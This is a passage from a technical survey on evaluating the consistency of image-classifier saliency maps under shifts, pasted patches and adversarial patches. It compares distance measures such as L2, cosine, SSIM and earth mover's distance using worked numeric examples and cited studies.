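| DINO-B | 51.3% | 50.0% | 83.4% | 82.3% |

A third test blacked out pixels from the least to the most important, and the class probability fell most slowly with DAVE's ranking. All three tests measure whether a map marks the right pixels. The evidence for stability under shifts is a set of example maps and includes no consistency score. In these examples, after a 5-degree rotation and shifts of 20 pixels sideways and 8 pixels vertically, DAVE kept marking the same features and two competing methods did not.

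### Fractions of a pixel

Cameras do not move in whole pixels, and a proof that covers a range of shifts needs a shift that can grow continuously. A fractional shift requires values between the pixels, so the tester has to interpolate. The simplest way is to blend neighbours. For a shift of $\theta$ pixels to the right, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1:

$$x'_i = (1 - \theta)\, x_i + \theta\, x_{i-1}$$

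Shifting an image by a fraction of a pixel with linear interpolation blurs it. A half-pixel horizontal shift turns alternating black and white columns into uniform grey. Sinc interpolation avoids the blur by treating the pixels as samples of a smooth signal, reconstructing that signal and sampling it at the shifted positions. To move an image by half a pixel, Michaeli and Soudry use sinc interpolation to enlarge it twofold, then shift the enlarged image by one pixel.

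A network can pass a test with whole-pixel shifts and still fail one with fractional shifts. According to *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), a layer whose output shifts correctly with every whole-pixel shift of its input does the same for fractional shifts only if it causes no aliasing. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, therefore address aliasing in the nonlinear layers as well as in the downsampling. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) instead uses the image's content to choose which positions each layer keeps. When Michaeli and Soudry built this selection method into the small XCiT, every predicted label stayed the same under whole-pixel cyclic shifts, but only 94 percent did under half-pixel ones.

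Munakata and colleagues use a blend. They fix a whole-pixel step in advance, and each pixel moves in a straight line from its old value to its value after the full step:

$$g(\theta, x) = (1 - \theta)\, x + \theta\, T x$$

where $T$ shifts the image by the full step and fills the gap with zeros. With a step of one pixel, this is the neighbour blend above. With a step of five, $\theta = 0.5$ does not move the digit by two and a half pixels. It produces a double exposure, with two half-bright digits five pixels apart. The advantage is that the formula is linear in $\theta$, so it can serve as an extra layer in front of the classifier.

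Applying the same blending formula to the old map makes the expected map a blend too, which the gradient law does not support. A cyclic sinc shift moves each frequency in the image without weakening it (with a possible exception at the very highest frequency), so its matrix satisfies $A^{-T} = A$ and the map should shift by the same fraction of a pixel. A blend weakens fine detail in the image, so $A^{-T}$ sharpens the map, whereas $A$ would blur it. For example, when the shift swaps two pixels and $\theta = 0.25$, the law turns the map $(1, 0)$ into $(1.5, -0.5)$, while blending gives $(0.75, 0.25)$.

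ReLU networks add a further difficulty because their gradients jump, while a blended map changes smoothly. The three-pixel network from earlier has the map $(1, 0, 1)$ at the image $(1, 2, 1.99)$ and, correctly, $(1, 1, 0)$ after a cyclic shift of one pixel. Between the two positions, the blended map is $(1, \theta, 1 - \theta)$, but the actual map switches to $(1, 1, 0)$ at $\theta \approx 0.01$ and stays there. The L2 distance between the blended and actual maps is 0 at both ends, about 1.4 just after the switch and 0.71 halfway, although the score stays between 2.99 and 3. A large inconsistency at a fraction of a step is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than the same value at a whole step.

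### Comparing the maps

The most reliable comparison undoes the shift on the new map and uses only the area that appears in both images. If the image moved five pixels to the right, the tester moves the new map five pixels to the left and drops the five columns that have no counterpart. This keeps 98 percent of the map for an image 224 pixels wide and 82 percent for a digit image 28 pixels wide. Ercan handles model outputs the same way, mapping each one back to the original coordinates and cropping it before comparing or averaging them. Because the maps from many shifts then share the same coordinates, the tester can also measure how much the saliency at each pixel varies across shifts.

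Any rescaling of map values should come after cropping, because otherwise one extreme value in a discarded column can change every value that remains. Undoing a whole-pixel shift leaves the map's values intact, but undoing a fractional shift requires interpolation, which may blur the new map, and that blurring alone can make it differ from the old one.

Pixels just inside the common area also need caution, because the network's filters cover the new scenery next to them. Excluding a wider margin reduces this effect, but in a deep network the new strip can influence the whole map. The tester can check how much of an inconsistency comes from downsampling by also testing a cyclic shift of the network's full stride, often 32 pixels. If the map follows that shift but not a shift of five pixels, the sampling grid is the likely cause.

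## Patches placed on the image

A patch is something added to an image, such as a sticker on a road sign, a watermark on a photograph or a smudge on a lens. Unlike a brightness shift or a translation, a patch has no single rule for how the attention map should change. A grey square in an empty corner should leave the map unchanged, but the same square over a dog's face removes evidence, so the map should change. The tester has to know how the patch affects the classification before working out the expected map.

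### Four effects of a patch

A four-pixel image can illustrate the possible effects of a patch. Pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ show a cat's ear and tail, and $x_3$ and $x_4$ are background. The cat score is $\max(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ and the dog score is $4\,\text{ReLU}(x_4 - 0.5)$. Each patch below changes one pixel, and the saliency maps are plain gradients.

| Patch | Image | Cat score | Cat map | Dog score | Dog map |
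|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.9 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Faint and irrelevant | (0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.9 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Hides the ear | (0, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Carries evidence for "cat" | (0.9, 0.6, 1, 0.1) | 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Misleads the classifier | (0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 1) | 0.9 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | (0, 0, 0, 4) |

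A faint, irrelevant patch should leave the map unchanged. As with brightness, if adding the patch does not change the score of any image near the original, the gradient stays the same at every pixel. An opaque patch replaces pixels instead of adding to them, so the gradient is guaranteed to stay the same only at the pixels that remain visible, as when darkening turns pixels black. The tester should therefore compare the maps only outside an opaque patch.

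A patch that hides part of the object should change the map under the patch, but the map may also change elsewhere. In the example, covering the ear makes the tail the strongest remaining evidence, so the tail's value rises from 0 to 1. A tester who allowed changes only under the patch would wrongly count this as an error.

If the patch carries evidence for the class, the map should move towards it. Whether a plain gradient map does this depends on how the network combines evidence. If the cat score were the sum $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, the gradient would be $(1, 1, 1, 0)$ in every row of the table, because changing a given pixel by the same amount would always have the same effect on the score. Input times gradient would still drop to zero at the hidden ear and rise at the added evidence.

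A patch built to mislead the classifier should stand out in an accurate map, because it causes the wrong label. In the example, it stands out only in the dog map, and the cat map does not change. A tester who checks only the original class's map would miss the patch. The attention inconsistency of Munakata and colleagues adds up the distances for all classes, so it would include the change in the dog map.

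The tester can calculate the expected map from the old one only for the irrelevant patch. The old maps don't show that the tail is the next-best evidence for "cat", or that the fourth pixel can switch the label to "dog". For the other patches, the tester can predict roughly where the map should gain or lose saliency, and check that against how removing the patch changes the scores.

### A rectangle of varying density

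Munakata and colleagues use a rectangular patch with a fixed position, width and height. Only its density $\theta$ varies, a number added to every pixel inside the rectangle. Pixel values are capped at 1 (white). When the patch is combined with other changes, the program first moves the digit, then adds the rectangle, then changes the brightness. The rectangle therefore stays in place when the digit moves, but gets brighter or darker with the rest of the image.

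Changing $\theta$ alone can turn a faint patch into one that hides the object. Suppose the rectangle covers part of a stroke with value 0.9 and some background with value 0. At $\theta = 0.05$, the values become 0.95 and 0.05, and the stroke is still clear. At $\theta = 1$, both values are 1, and a white block hides that part of the stroke. The same rectangle hides nothing on an empty part of the image, although a bright bar near a digit may look like an extra stroke.

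Munakata and colleagues do not state explicitly what map they expect when a patch is placed on the image. In one passage, they compute the expected map by applying the image transformation to the gradient, with parameters $\theta'$ that they do not explain there. If $\theta'$ included the patch's density, the rectangle would be drawn on the expected map, and a denser patch would be marked as more important regardless of its effect on the score. More plausibly, they expect a patch, like a brightness change, to leave the map unchanged.

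That rule suits a thin patch on the background. It is wrong for a dense patch across a stroke, because a good classifier should then depend on different pixels. A large inconsistency at high density may therefore mean that the network adapted correctly. The same problem affects their comparison of transformations, in which darkening one digit disrupted its map more than patching did, and their proofs over combined patch and brightness changes.

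### An uninformative block beside a digit

Testing whether maps ignore an irrelevant patch requires a network that is known to ignore it. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built a dataset for this purpose called BlockMNIST. Each image consists of two 28-by-28 blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, called the null block, always contains the same kind of square made of horizontal, vertical and slanted lines. The vertical order of the blocks is random.

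A ResNet18 and a simple fully connected network both classified 99.99 percent of the test images correctly. Blacking out the null block left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks did not need it. The gradient maps still marked both blocks.

Shah and colleagues suspected that random placement was the cause. A digit can appear in either half, so a network has to respond to digit-like strokes in both. They tested this with a second dataset, in which the digit was always on top. The gradients of networks trained on it highlighted the digit and largely ignored the null block. These networks also relied on the digit's position, since their accuracy fell to about 55 percent when the digit was at the bottom, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

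The mechanism is easier to see in a simpler dataset, where each example is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which is also the label, and the other nine numbers are 0. The score $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$ classifies every example correctly, and its gradient is 1 at all five positions, including the four that contain 0. Shah and colleagues trained a wide ReLU network on this data, and its gradients weighted the five positions equally. They also proved a more general version of this effect, which they call feature leakage, for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. If the network separates the classes by the largest possible margin, its gradient can be equally strong in every block where the signal ever appears and zero in all other blocks.

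Such a gradient correctly measures sensitivity, because writing a 1 into any of the five positions would raise the score. Shah and colleagues accept that this seems natural in hindsight, but point out that it can mislead someone who wants to know what mattered in a particular image. On BlockMNIST, that person would conclude that the square of lines was evidence for the digit.

Other methods besides plain gradients also marked the null block: Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion (covering parts of the image and recording the change in output). The occlusion result is the most surprising, because occlusion measures the output directly. It may mean the null block does affect the class score slightly, though almost never enough to change the label.

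BlockMNIST is used to examine single maps, whereas a consistency test compares two. Suppose a tester starts with a digit above an empty block and then adds the square of lines to that block. If the gradient was already strong there because a digit could have appeared in that position, the maps before and after may agree well. The network would then pass the consistency test even though both maps highlight an area that contains no evidence.

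### Objects pasted onto scenes

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) uses photographs instead of digits. Its dataset, BAM, combines ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, with ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Yang and Kim resized each object to between a third and a half of the scene's size and pasted it at a random place, making 1,000 images for each of the 100 pairings. Every image has both an object label and a scene label, so the same images can train an object classifier and a scene classifier, which need different parts of the picture.

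Yang and Kim checked that the classifiers had learned as intended. Without the pasted objects, the object classifier's accuracy fell from 91.1 to 9.7 percent, about the level of guessing, while the scene classifier's rose from 94.0 to 95.5 percent. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the scene classifier's accuracy fell to 9.8 percent and the object classifier's rose to 93.1 percent.

They then compared the maps in three ways. The most direct parallel to a consistency test uses a patch that is easy to see but has no effect on the output. Starting from the pixels of a dog, a program adjusts the patch $\delta$ until the class scores are almost the same with and without it. In one example, the list of scores changed by 0.2 in length, compared with a total length of 31.9, and the patch still looked like a dog. With $g$ for the average map value in the area of the dog, the map passes if

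$$\frac{|g(x + \delta) - g(x)|}{g(x)} < 0.1$$

Yang and Kim chose the 10 percent limit by eye, as the point where the difference became visible. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did best. Most of the other methods gave the dog much higher values in more than 80 percent of the images. Integrated Gradients and input times gradient multiply by the pixel values, so a conspicuous dog can appear in their maps even if it doesn't affect the output. The dog's outline also stood out in the Guided Backpropagation maps.

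A map can fail this test without being wrong. The program matched the scores of an image and its patched copy, but two images can have equal scores and different gradients, as in the earlier swap example. The gradient of a deep network varies from image to image, although Yang and Kim describe it as fixed because the model is fixed. The comparison between methods is more convincing. All the methods ran on the same network and images, so the network alone is unlikely to explain why some failed much more often than others.

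In another comparison, Yang and Kim measured how often the scene classifier's map gives a pasted object less weight than the piece of scene it covers. It usually should, because the object doesn't help the classifier recognise the scene. A random choice of region would meet this condition about half the time. Grad-CAM and plain gradients again did best.

The remaining comparison varies how useful the patch is to the classifier. Yang and Kim trained ten scene classifiers, pasting dogs into every image of one scene class for the first, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. Dogs are strong evidence for "bamboo forest" if they appear only in bamboo forests, but no evidence if they appear in every class. As expected, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 percent for the first classifier, but only from 95 to 93 percent for the last. An accurate map should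 therefore give the dog less weight with each successive classifier. Grad-CAM followed this decline closely. The other map methods changed far less, and Guided Backpropagation showed the dog's edges almost equally in every case.

Plain gradients did well on the first two comparisons and poorly on the last. They seldom assigned too much importance to an irrelevant patch, but they also responded weakly when the patch became relevant. Plain gradients would do well on a consistency test that used only irrelevant patches, because the test would miss this weak response.

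### Image grids

Grid tests, like the one Wróbel and colleagues ran on vision transformers, use patches that carry class evidence, each a photograph of a different class. The score is the share of a class's positive map values that falls on that class's photograph. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, used this score with three-by-three grids, where a perfect map scores 1 and an evenly spread map scores 1/9. They used only photographs that the network classified with high confidence, because a map can't be expected to highlight a class that the network does not recognise.

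*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extends the same authors' *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) to more networks. It uses two-by-two grids of photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 percent confidence. At the pixel level, plain gradients, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance, with positive values almost as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. Applied to the last convolutional layer, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients were about as good as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore comes from the layer where people normally use it.

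Speckle causes part of the problem at pixel level. Blurring VGG19's Integrated Gradients maps let positive and negative values cancel, and the blurred maps outperformed Grad-CAM. But the strongest blur was 257 pixels across, wider than one 224-pixel cell, so a map blurred that much can highlight the correct photograph without showing which part of it matters.

The network can also cause a low score. Rao and colleagues give the example of a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. The network classifies each photograph correctly on its own, but in the grid the features of one dog also raise the network's score for the other breed. A map that marks both dogs is then correct but gets a lower score.

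To remove this ambiguity, they changed the network instead of the image. In a setting called DiFull, the network processes each cell separately and gives each its own final classifier, so a photograph in one cell cannot influence the score of another. They also put the same class in two opposite corners. If a map for the top-left classifier marks the bottom-right photograph, the map is certainly wrong.

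The ranking changed completely. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and input times gradient were nearly perfect, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class, because it averages the gradient over all the cells. For example, suppose one feature map has the values $(1, 0, 0, 1)$ in the four cells, and the top-left score is 4 times the first value. The gradient is $(4, 0, 0, 0)$. Grad-CAM averages it to a single weight of 1 and multiplies the whole feature map by that weight, which gives $(1, 0, 0, 1)$. Half of the map's total is then in the fourth cell, whose photograph has no effect on the score.

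If a pasted patch carries evidence, such as a second dog added to a photograph of a dog, a Grad-CAM map may mark it simply because it resembles the first dog, whether or not the network uses it. A plain gradient map assigns zero to a patch that is disconnected from the output, but it may be too noisy to show a patch that does matter.

### Patches that change the label

A patch built to mislead a classifier is the clearest case in which the cause of a changed prediction is known, because the classifier was right before the patch and wrong after it, and nothing else in the image changed. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared two convolutional networks with two vision transformers of similar size, training each pair with the same procedure. The DeiT transformers divide a 224-pixel-wide image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The attack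 fills one of these squares with random noise, then adjusts its pixels over 10,000 steps to make the correct class as unlikely as possible.

Gu and colleagues then measured how much of the gradient map for the wrong label fell inside the square. The square covers 0.51 percent of the image, so a perfectly even map would have 0.51 percent of its total there.

| Network | Images misclassified with one patch | Share of gradient inside the patch | Strongest pixel lies in the patch |
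|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 30.6% | 0.55% | 0.25% of cases |
| DeiT-small | 61.5% | 2.21% | 9.63% of cases |
| ResNet18 | 39.4% | 0.38% | 0.05% of cases |
| DeiT-tiny | 63.3% | 1.33% | 6.49% of cases |

On the ResNets, the patch received about as much of the gradient as any other area of its size, or less. The maps looked similar before and after the attack, although the patch had changed the predicted label. On the transformers, the patch's share of the gradient was roughly three to four times its share of the image area. The patch was often visible in the map, but the strongest pixel was outside it in more than 90 percent of cases.

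The ResNet result is a serious problem for a consistency test. A tester who expected an unchanged map would record a low inconsistency for the ResNet, even though a small square had changed the image's label. The transformers would get a higher inconsistency, which would look like a fault, though their maps describe the cause of the error better.

Saturation is one possible reason a gradient misses a decisive patch. If the dog score in the four-pixel example could not rise above 1, the misleading patch would still make it the higher score, by 1 to 0.9, but the gradient at the fourth pixel would be 0. Changing that pixel slightly would not change the score, while removing the patch would restore the correct label. An attack that adjusts the patch for thousands of steps may well end at a point where the score no longer responds to small changes.

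Ordinary corruption, unlike patches designed to fool a network, harmed ResNet50 more than DeiT-small. Gu and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption at full strength to randomly chosen squares. With 96 of the 196 squares corrupted, ResNet50 misclassified 18.2 percent of the images and DeiT-small 7.4 percent. Gradient maps could not explain the difference. When few squares were corrupted, gradient noise hid the changes, and when many were corrupted, the maps no longer had a meaningful pattern, so neither case showed whether the maps had changed correctly. Gu and colleagues then used Attention Rollout, which draws on the transformer's attention layers, and found that DeiT gave less weight to corrupted squares on the object.

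The patches in these experiments were designed only to change the label. An attacker who knows which map method the tester uses can design a patch that changes the label and also keeps saliency values low in the area it covers. A map that doesn't highlight a patch is therefore weak evidence that no patch affected the decision.

### Are pasted patches a fair test?

A common objection to all these tests is that a pasted patch makes an image unlike anything in the training data. A dog pasted into a bedroom photo has hard edges and the wrong lighting, and a network may respond to these in ways that reveal little about its behaviour on real photographs. Covering an object has the same problem. Rao and colleagues note that a region filled with a uniform value can still affect the output through its shape and position, so covering an object with a grey square does not just remove the evidence for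 it.

BAM and BlockMNIST avoid part of the objection by training the networks on the composites, so the patches are familiar. The design of the dataset determines which parts of the image can help with the task, but it does not prove that a network uses those parts, so the accuracy checks with the object, scene or null block removed are essential.

However, the known answer applies only to the network trained on the composites. Yang and Kim accept that a method that does well on BAM may still fail on natural images, but they argue that BAM is an easier test, so a method that fails it will probably fail harder ones too. Composites are therefore better suited to ruling methods out than to approving them. Their layout also affects the result. In BlockMNIST, placing the digit at random produced the leakage, and fixing its position mostly removed it.

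Training on composites does not make a patch less conspicuous, either. Clark and colleagues found that maps follow visually striking features whether or not they are informative. They warn that artificial lesions inserted into medical images can make a map method look better than it is, because the method may mark the lesion for standing out rather than because the network uses it. The same tendency makes a method look worse when the striking patch is irrelevant, as with the functionless dog. Clark and colleagues call for tests in which the informative parts blend in with the rest of the image.

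For a network that is already trained, a tester can use pairs of real images. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) does this for classifiers that detect AI-edited photographs. It uses a record of which area the editing tool changed, and replaces that area with the corresponding pixels from the original photograph instead of deleting it. Both versions look natural, so a change in the classifier's score is easier to attribute to the edit. The method requires a matching original for every image, and it works less well when the evidence has no clear location. For example, a sign of AI generation can be a texture spread over the whole picture, so no single patch contains what the map should mark.

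## Measuring the distance between two maps

A distance measure expresses the difference between the actual map and the expected map as a number. The choice of measure matters because some give the same value whether a peak has moved by one pixel or across the whole image, and others are unaffected when every value in a map doubles. In the formulas below, $e$ is the expected map, $a$ is the actual map, and each has $N$ pixels.

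### Comparing values pixel by pixel

The L1 and L2 norms add up the differences at each pixel:

$$\|a-e\|_1 = \sum_i |a_i - e_i|, \qquad \|a-e\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - e_i)^2}$$

The L1 and L2 distances both respond to changes in sign and overall strength, but L2 gives more weight to large errors. Ten pixels that are each off by 0.1 give an L1 distance of 1 and an L2 distance of 0.32, while one pixel that is off by 1 gives 1 on both. Neither distance depends on where in the image the errors are. Both also tend to grow with the number of pixels, so a value from a small digit image is hard to compare with one from a photograph.

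Cosine similarity is the dot product of the two maps divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1. Multiplying either map by a positive constant doesn't change it, but flipping the sign of one map flips its sign. For maps scaled to length 1, the squared L2 distance equals $2 - 2\cos(a,e)$, so each measure can be computed from the other.

Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of the maps after subtracting each map's mean, $\bar a$ or $\bar e$:

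$$r(a,e) = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(e_i-\bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i-\bar e)^2}}$$

It therefore also ignores a constant added to every pixel. This can hide a real change in a gradient map, because a value of zero means that the pixel has no effect on the score.

### Comparing ranks

Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank in its own map and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. With $R(a)$ for the list of ranks,

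$$\rho(a,e) = r\big(R(a), R(e)\big)$$

Rank correlation is 1 whenever two maps put their pixels in the same order, even if the values differ. All ranks count equally, so the order of thousands of unimportant pixels can outweigh the order of the few that matter. The tester also has to decide whether to rank signed or absolute values, since a pixel with a gradient of −5 may come last by signed value and first by absolute value.

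Top-k overlap looks only at the strongest pixels. If $S_k$ and $T_k$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-valued pixels in the expected and actual maps, the overlap is

$$\frac{|S_k \cap T_k|}{k}$$

Top-$k$ overlap does not depend on the order within the top $k$ or on the values below the cut-off. A tiny change at the cut-off can have a large effect, though. For example, the maps $(1, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1)$ have an L2 distance of only 0.014, but their top-1 overlap is 0.

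### Structural similarity and earth mover's distance

Structural similarity (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. It compares two pictures in small windows and averages the results. In each window,

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_a\mu_e + C_1}{\mu_a^2 + \mu_e^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{ae} + C_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2 + C_2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{ae}$ the covariance of the two windows. The left fraction compares average values, and the right one compares contrast and pattern. SSIM is sensitive to strength and to position, but not to how far a peak has moved once it has left the window.

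The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by numbers close to zero, but they can dominate the score. *COSE* gives $C_1 = 0.01$ and $C_2 = 0.03$ for maps with values from 0 to 1. With these constants, two uncorrelated windows with equal means and standard deviations of 0.1 score $0.03/0.05 = 0.6$. With $C_2 = 0.0009$, a common setting in image software, the same windows score 0.04. Where both maps are almost blank, the score is close to 1 with either value of $C_2$, so a large empty background raises the average.

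Earth mover's distance (EMD) is the only one of these measures built around position. It treats each map as piles of earth and finds the least work needed to turn one map into the other. *Diagnosing Forward Operator Error Using Optimal Transport* (2018) defines it for maps with no negative values and equal totals. For pixels, the definition becomes

$$\text{EMD}(a,e) = \min_{f \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\, d_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j f_{ij} = a_i, \quad \sum_i f_{ij} = e_j$$

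where $f_{ij}$ is the amount moved from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. Gradient maps seldom meet these conditions, so the tester has to prepare them. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) takes absolute values, scales both maps to the same total, and divides the result by the largest distance between any two pixels. This removes sign and overall strength. The formula in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) also allows for unequal totals, adding a penalty equal to the difference in totals times the largest distance.

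### A five-pixel example

The table compares the expected map $(0,0,1,0,0)$ with five actual maps. The SSIM values use a single window and no constants, and EMD uses absolute values scaled to sum to 1.

| Actual map | L1 | L2 | Cosine | Pearson | Spearman | Top-1 | SSIM | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel away, (0,0,0,1,0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Two pixels away, (0,0,0,0,1) | 2 | 1.41 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 2 |
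| Doubled, (0,0,2,0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Raised by 1, (1,1,2,1,1) | 5 | 2.24 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Sign reversed, (0,0,−1,0,0) | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only EMD distinguishes a one-pixel displacement from a two-pixel displacement. It also gives the raised map the same value as a one-pixel displacement, because the whole map's weight lies on average one pixel from the centre. If the maps were not scaled and EMD included the penalty for unequal totals, the doubled map would get an EMD of 4, twice the value for a peak displaced by two pixels.

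The reversed map has an SSIM of 1 only because both fractions in the formula equal −1, and their product is 1. SSIM was designed for pictures, which have no negative values, so anyone who applies it to signed gradients should check for this false match.

A blank map, $(0,0,0,0,0)$, has an L2 distance of 1 from the expected map, so a network that no longer responds to the image scores as more consistent than one whose map is shifted by one pixel. The cosine is undefined for a blank map because the map's length is zero. Reporting the lengths of both maps alongside any distance shows when a map is blank.

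### Speckled maps and smooth maps

Raw gradient maps contain many isolated spikes like the one in the example. If the spikes move by one pixel, a pixel-by-pixel measure may score the two maps as unrelated, although a person would see almost the same picture.

Slight blurring makes the cosine reflect distance. Replacing each value in the five-pixel maps with the mean of its three-pixel neighbourhood raises the cosine from 0 to 0.67 for the one-pixel displacement and to 0.41 for the two-pixel one. But blurring also makes any two maps look more alike. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) prove in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that averaging over a square neighbourhood never increases the L2 distance between two maps. The 3-by-3 mean filter that Munakata and colleagues allow can therefore lower the inconsistency under a brightness change but not raise it, so a threshold chosen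 for raw gradients is too lenient for filtered ones.

Coarse maps have the opposite problem, because a high cosine is poor evidence that the map followed the object. In the earlier Grad-CAM example, if the object moves 5 pixels and the map does not move, the cosine between the actual and expected maps is still 0.97. The EMD would be 5 pixels, the full error.

EMD, in turn, understates the difference between speckled maps. The maps $(1,0,1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,1,0,1)$ have no bright pixel in common, yet their EMD after scaling is only 1, because each bright pixel has to move only one place. Similarly, when noise covers a whole image, most of it has to move only a short way to match other noise of the same kind. EMD works best on maps with a few clear peaks.

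Some map methods do their own smoothing, which can raise the similarity score. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a "robust" one, trained to ignore small changes designed to cause errors. The plain gradient maps of the two networks had an average SSIM of 0.239. Using Guided Backpropagation for the ordinary network raised the average to 0.377. SmoothGrad also raised it, by up to about 1.4 times, and the similarity increased with the number of noisy copies averaged. The networks had not changed, so these increases came from the map methods.

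In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) propose describing a map's texture before choosing a measure. They calculate how much of the map's total saliency lies on the edges of its marked areas, and how evenly the values are spread within small patches. They use these two numbers to sort maps into compact regions, outlines, broad spreads and scattered points. Their experiments compare maps with hand-made or synthetic masks rather than with other maps, but the difference between scattered and compact maps affects both kinds of comparison.

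### Measures used in practice

Munakata and colleagues use the L2 distance between raw gradients, summed over all classes, and also allow L1. Their method finds the smallest and largest inconsistency over a range of transformations, which is practical when the distance is convex (its graph curves upwards like a bowl), because an optimiser then can't get stuck in a false minimum. The L1 and L2 norms are convex, but cosine similarity is not. The distance doesn't need to be convex for brightness changes, because the gradient and the expected map are both constant inside an activation region, so one sample gives the inconsistency for the whole region.

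Crabbé and van der Schaar's cosine similarity makes it easier to compare networks with different gradient strengths. It can't test predictions about strength, such as the rule that the gradient doubles when the contrast halves and the score stays the same. Testing those requires L1 or L2 distance, or a direct comparison of the gradients' lengths.

*COSE* undoes any geometric transformation on the new map and then compares the two maps with SSIM, because SSIM reflects human perception of images. The paper notes that earlier studies used different measures, and reports that Pearson correlation gave similar results. SSIM remains common, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses it to measure how stable maps are when the input changes.

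Another practice is to report Pearson correlation together with the overlap of the 1,000 strongest pixels. They complement each other because Pearson uses every pixel, while the overlap covers only the top 2 percent of a 224-by-224 image. Neither detects a change in the map's overall strength, and both treat a strong pixel that has moved slightly as if it had moved far.

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) uses a simple measure of displacement alongside Pearson correlation and two other measures. The displacement is the distance between the two maps' centres of mass, divided by the image's diagonal. A map's centre of mass is the average position of its pixels, weighted by their values. This measure takes much less computation than EMD and gives the same ordering for the displaced peaks in the five-pixel example. But $(1,0,0,0,1)$ has the same centre of mass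 as $(0,0,1,0,0)$, so the measured displacement can be zero even when a map splits into two halves.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also lists normalised cross-correlation and mutual information among the measures that researchers have applied to saliency maps.

### When the measure changes the verdict

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. A map that depends on what the network learned should change. They used four measures: Spearman correlation of signed values, Spearman correlation of absolute values, SSIM, and Pearson correlation between summaries of each map's edge directions.

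For Integrated Gradients and input times gradient on Inception v3, the signed Spearman correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The other three measures still showed considerable similarity, and the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible in the maps. The random weights had scrambled the signs, but multiplying by the image had preserved the outline. A map can likewise score well on a consistency test that uses absolute values just because the object's outline moved correctly.

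Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that if two maps are not negatively related, uncorrelated noise gives the largest apparent change under SSIM, Spearman correlation and squared error. A noisy method therefore seems very responsive to randomizing the network's weights, whatever its maps contain. In their experiments, plain gradient maps changed more than Guided Backpropagation maps. But Guided Backpropagation was substantially better at identifying the regions that affect the output, which they tested by replacing regions with blurred copies.

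Speckle lowers the similarity between two maps, which helps plain gradients in a randomisation test but hurts them in a consistency test, where high similarity is the goal. Neither test's score separates speckle from a real change in what the network depends on. Binder and colleagues conclude that a similarity score can show whether randomisation had an effect, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. Ranking methods by small gaps in their consistency scores calls for the same caution.

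Top-k overlap has drawn criticism for being too strict. Kamath and colleagues found that under this measure, random noise could appear to damage a map as much as an attack designed for that purpose, because shifts of one or two pixels count as total failures. They propose counting a top pixel in the new map as a match if it lies within $w$ pixels of any top pixel in the old one:

$$\frac{|T_k \cap N_w(S_k)|}{k}$$

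where $N_w(S_k)$ contains every pixel in a square of width $2w+1$ around a member of $S_k$. In the five-pixel example, with $w = 1$, the peak one pixel away now scores 1 and the peak two pixels away still scores 0. They also tried choosing top pixels that are spread out, by blocking the neighbourhood of each pixel once they had picked it.

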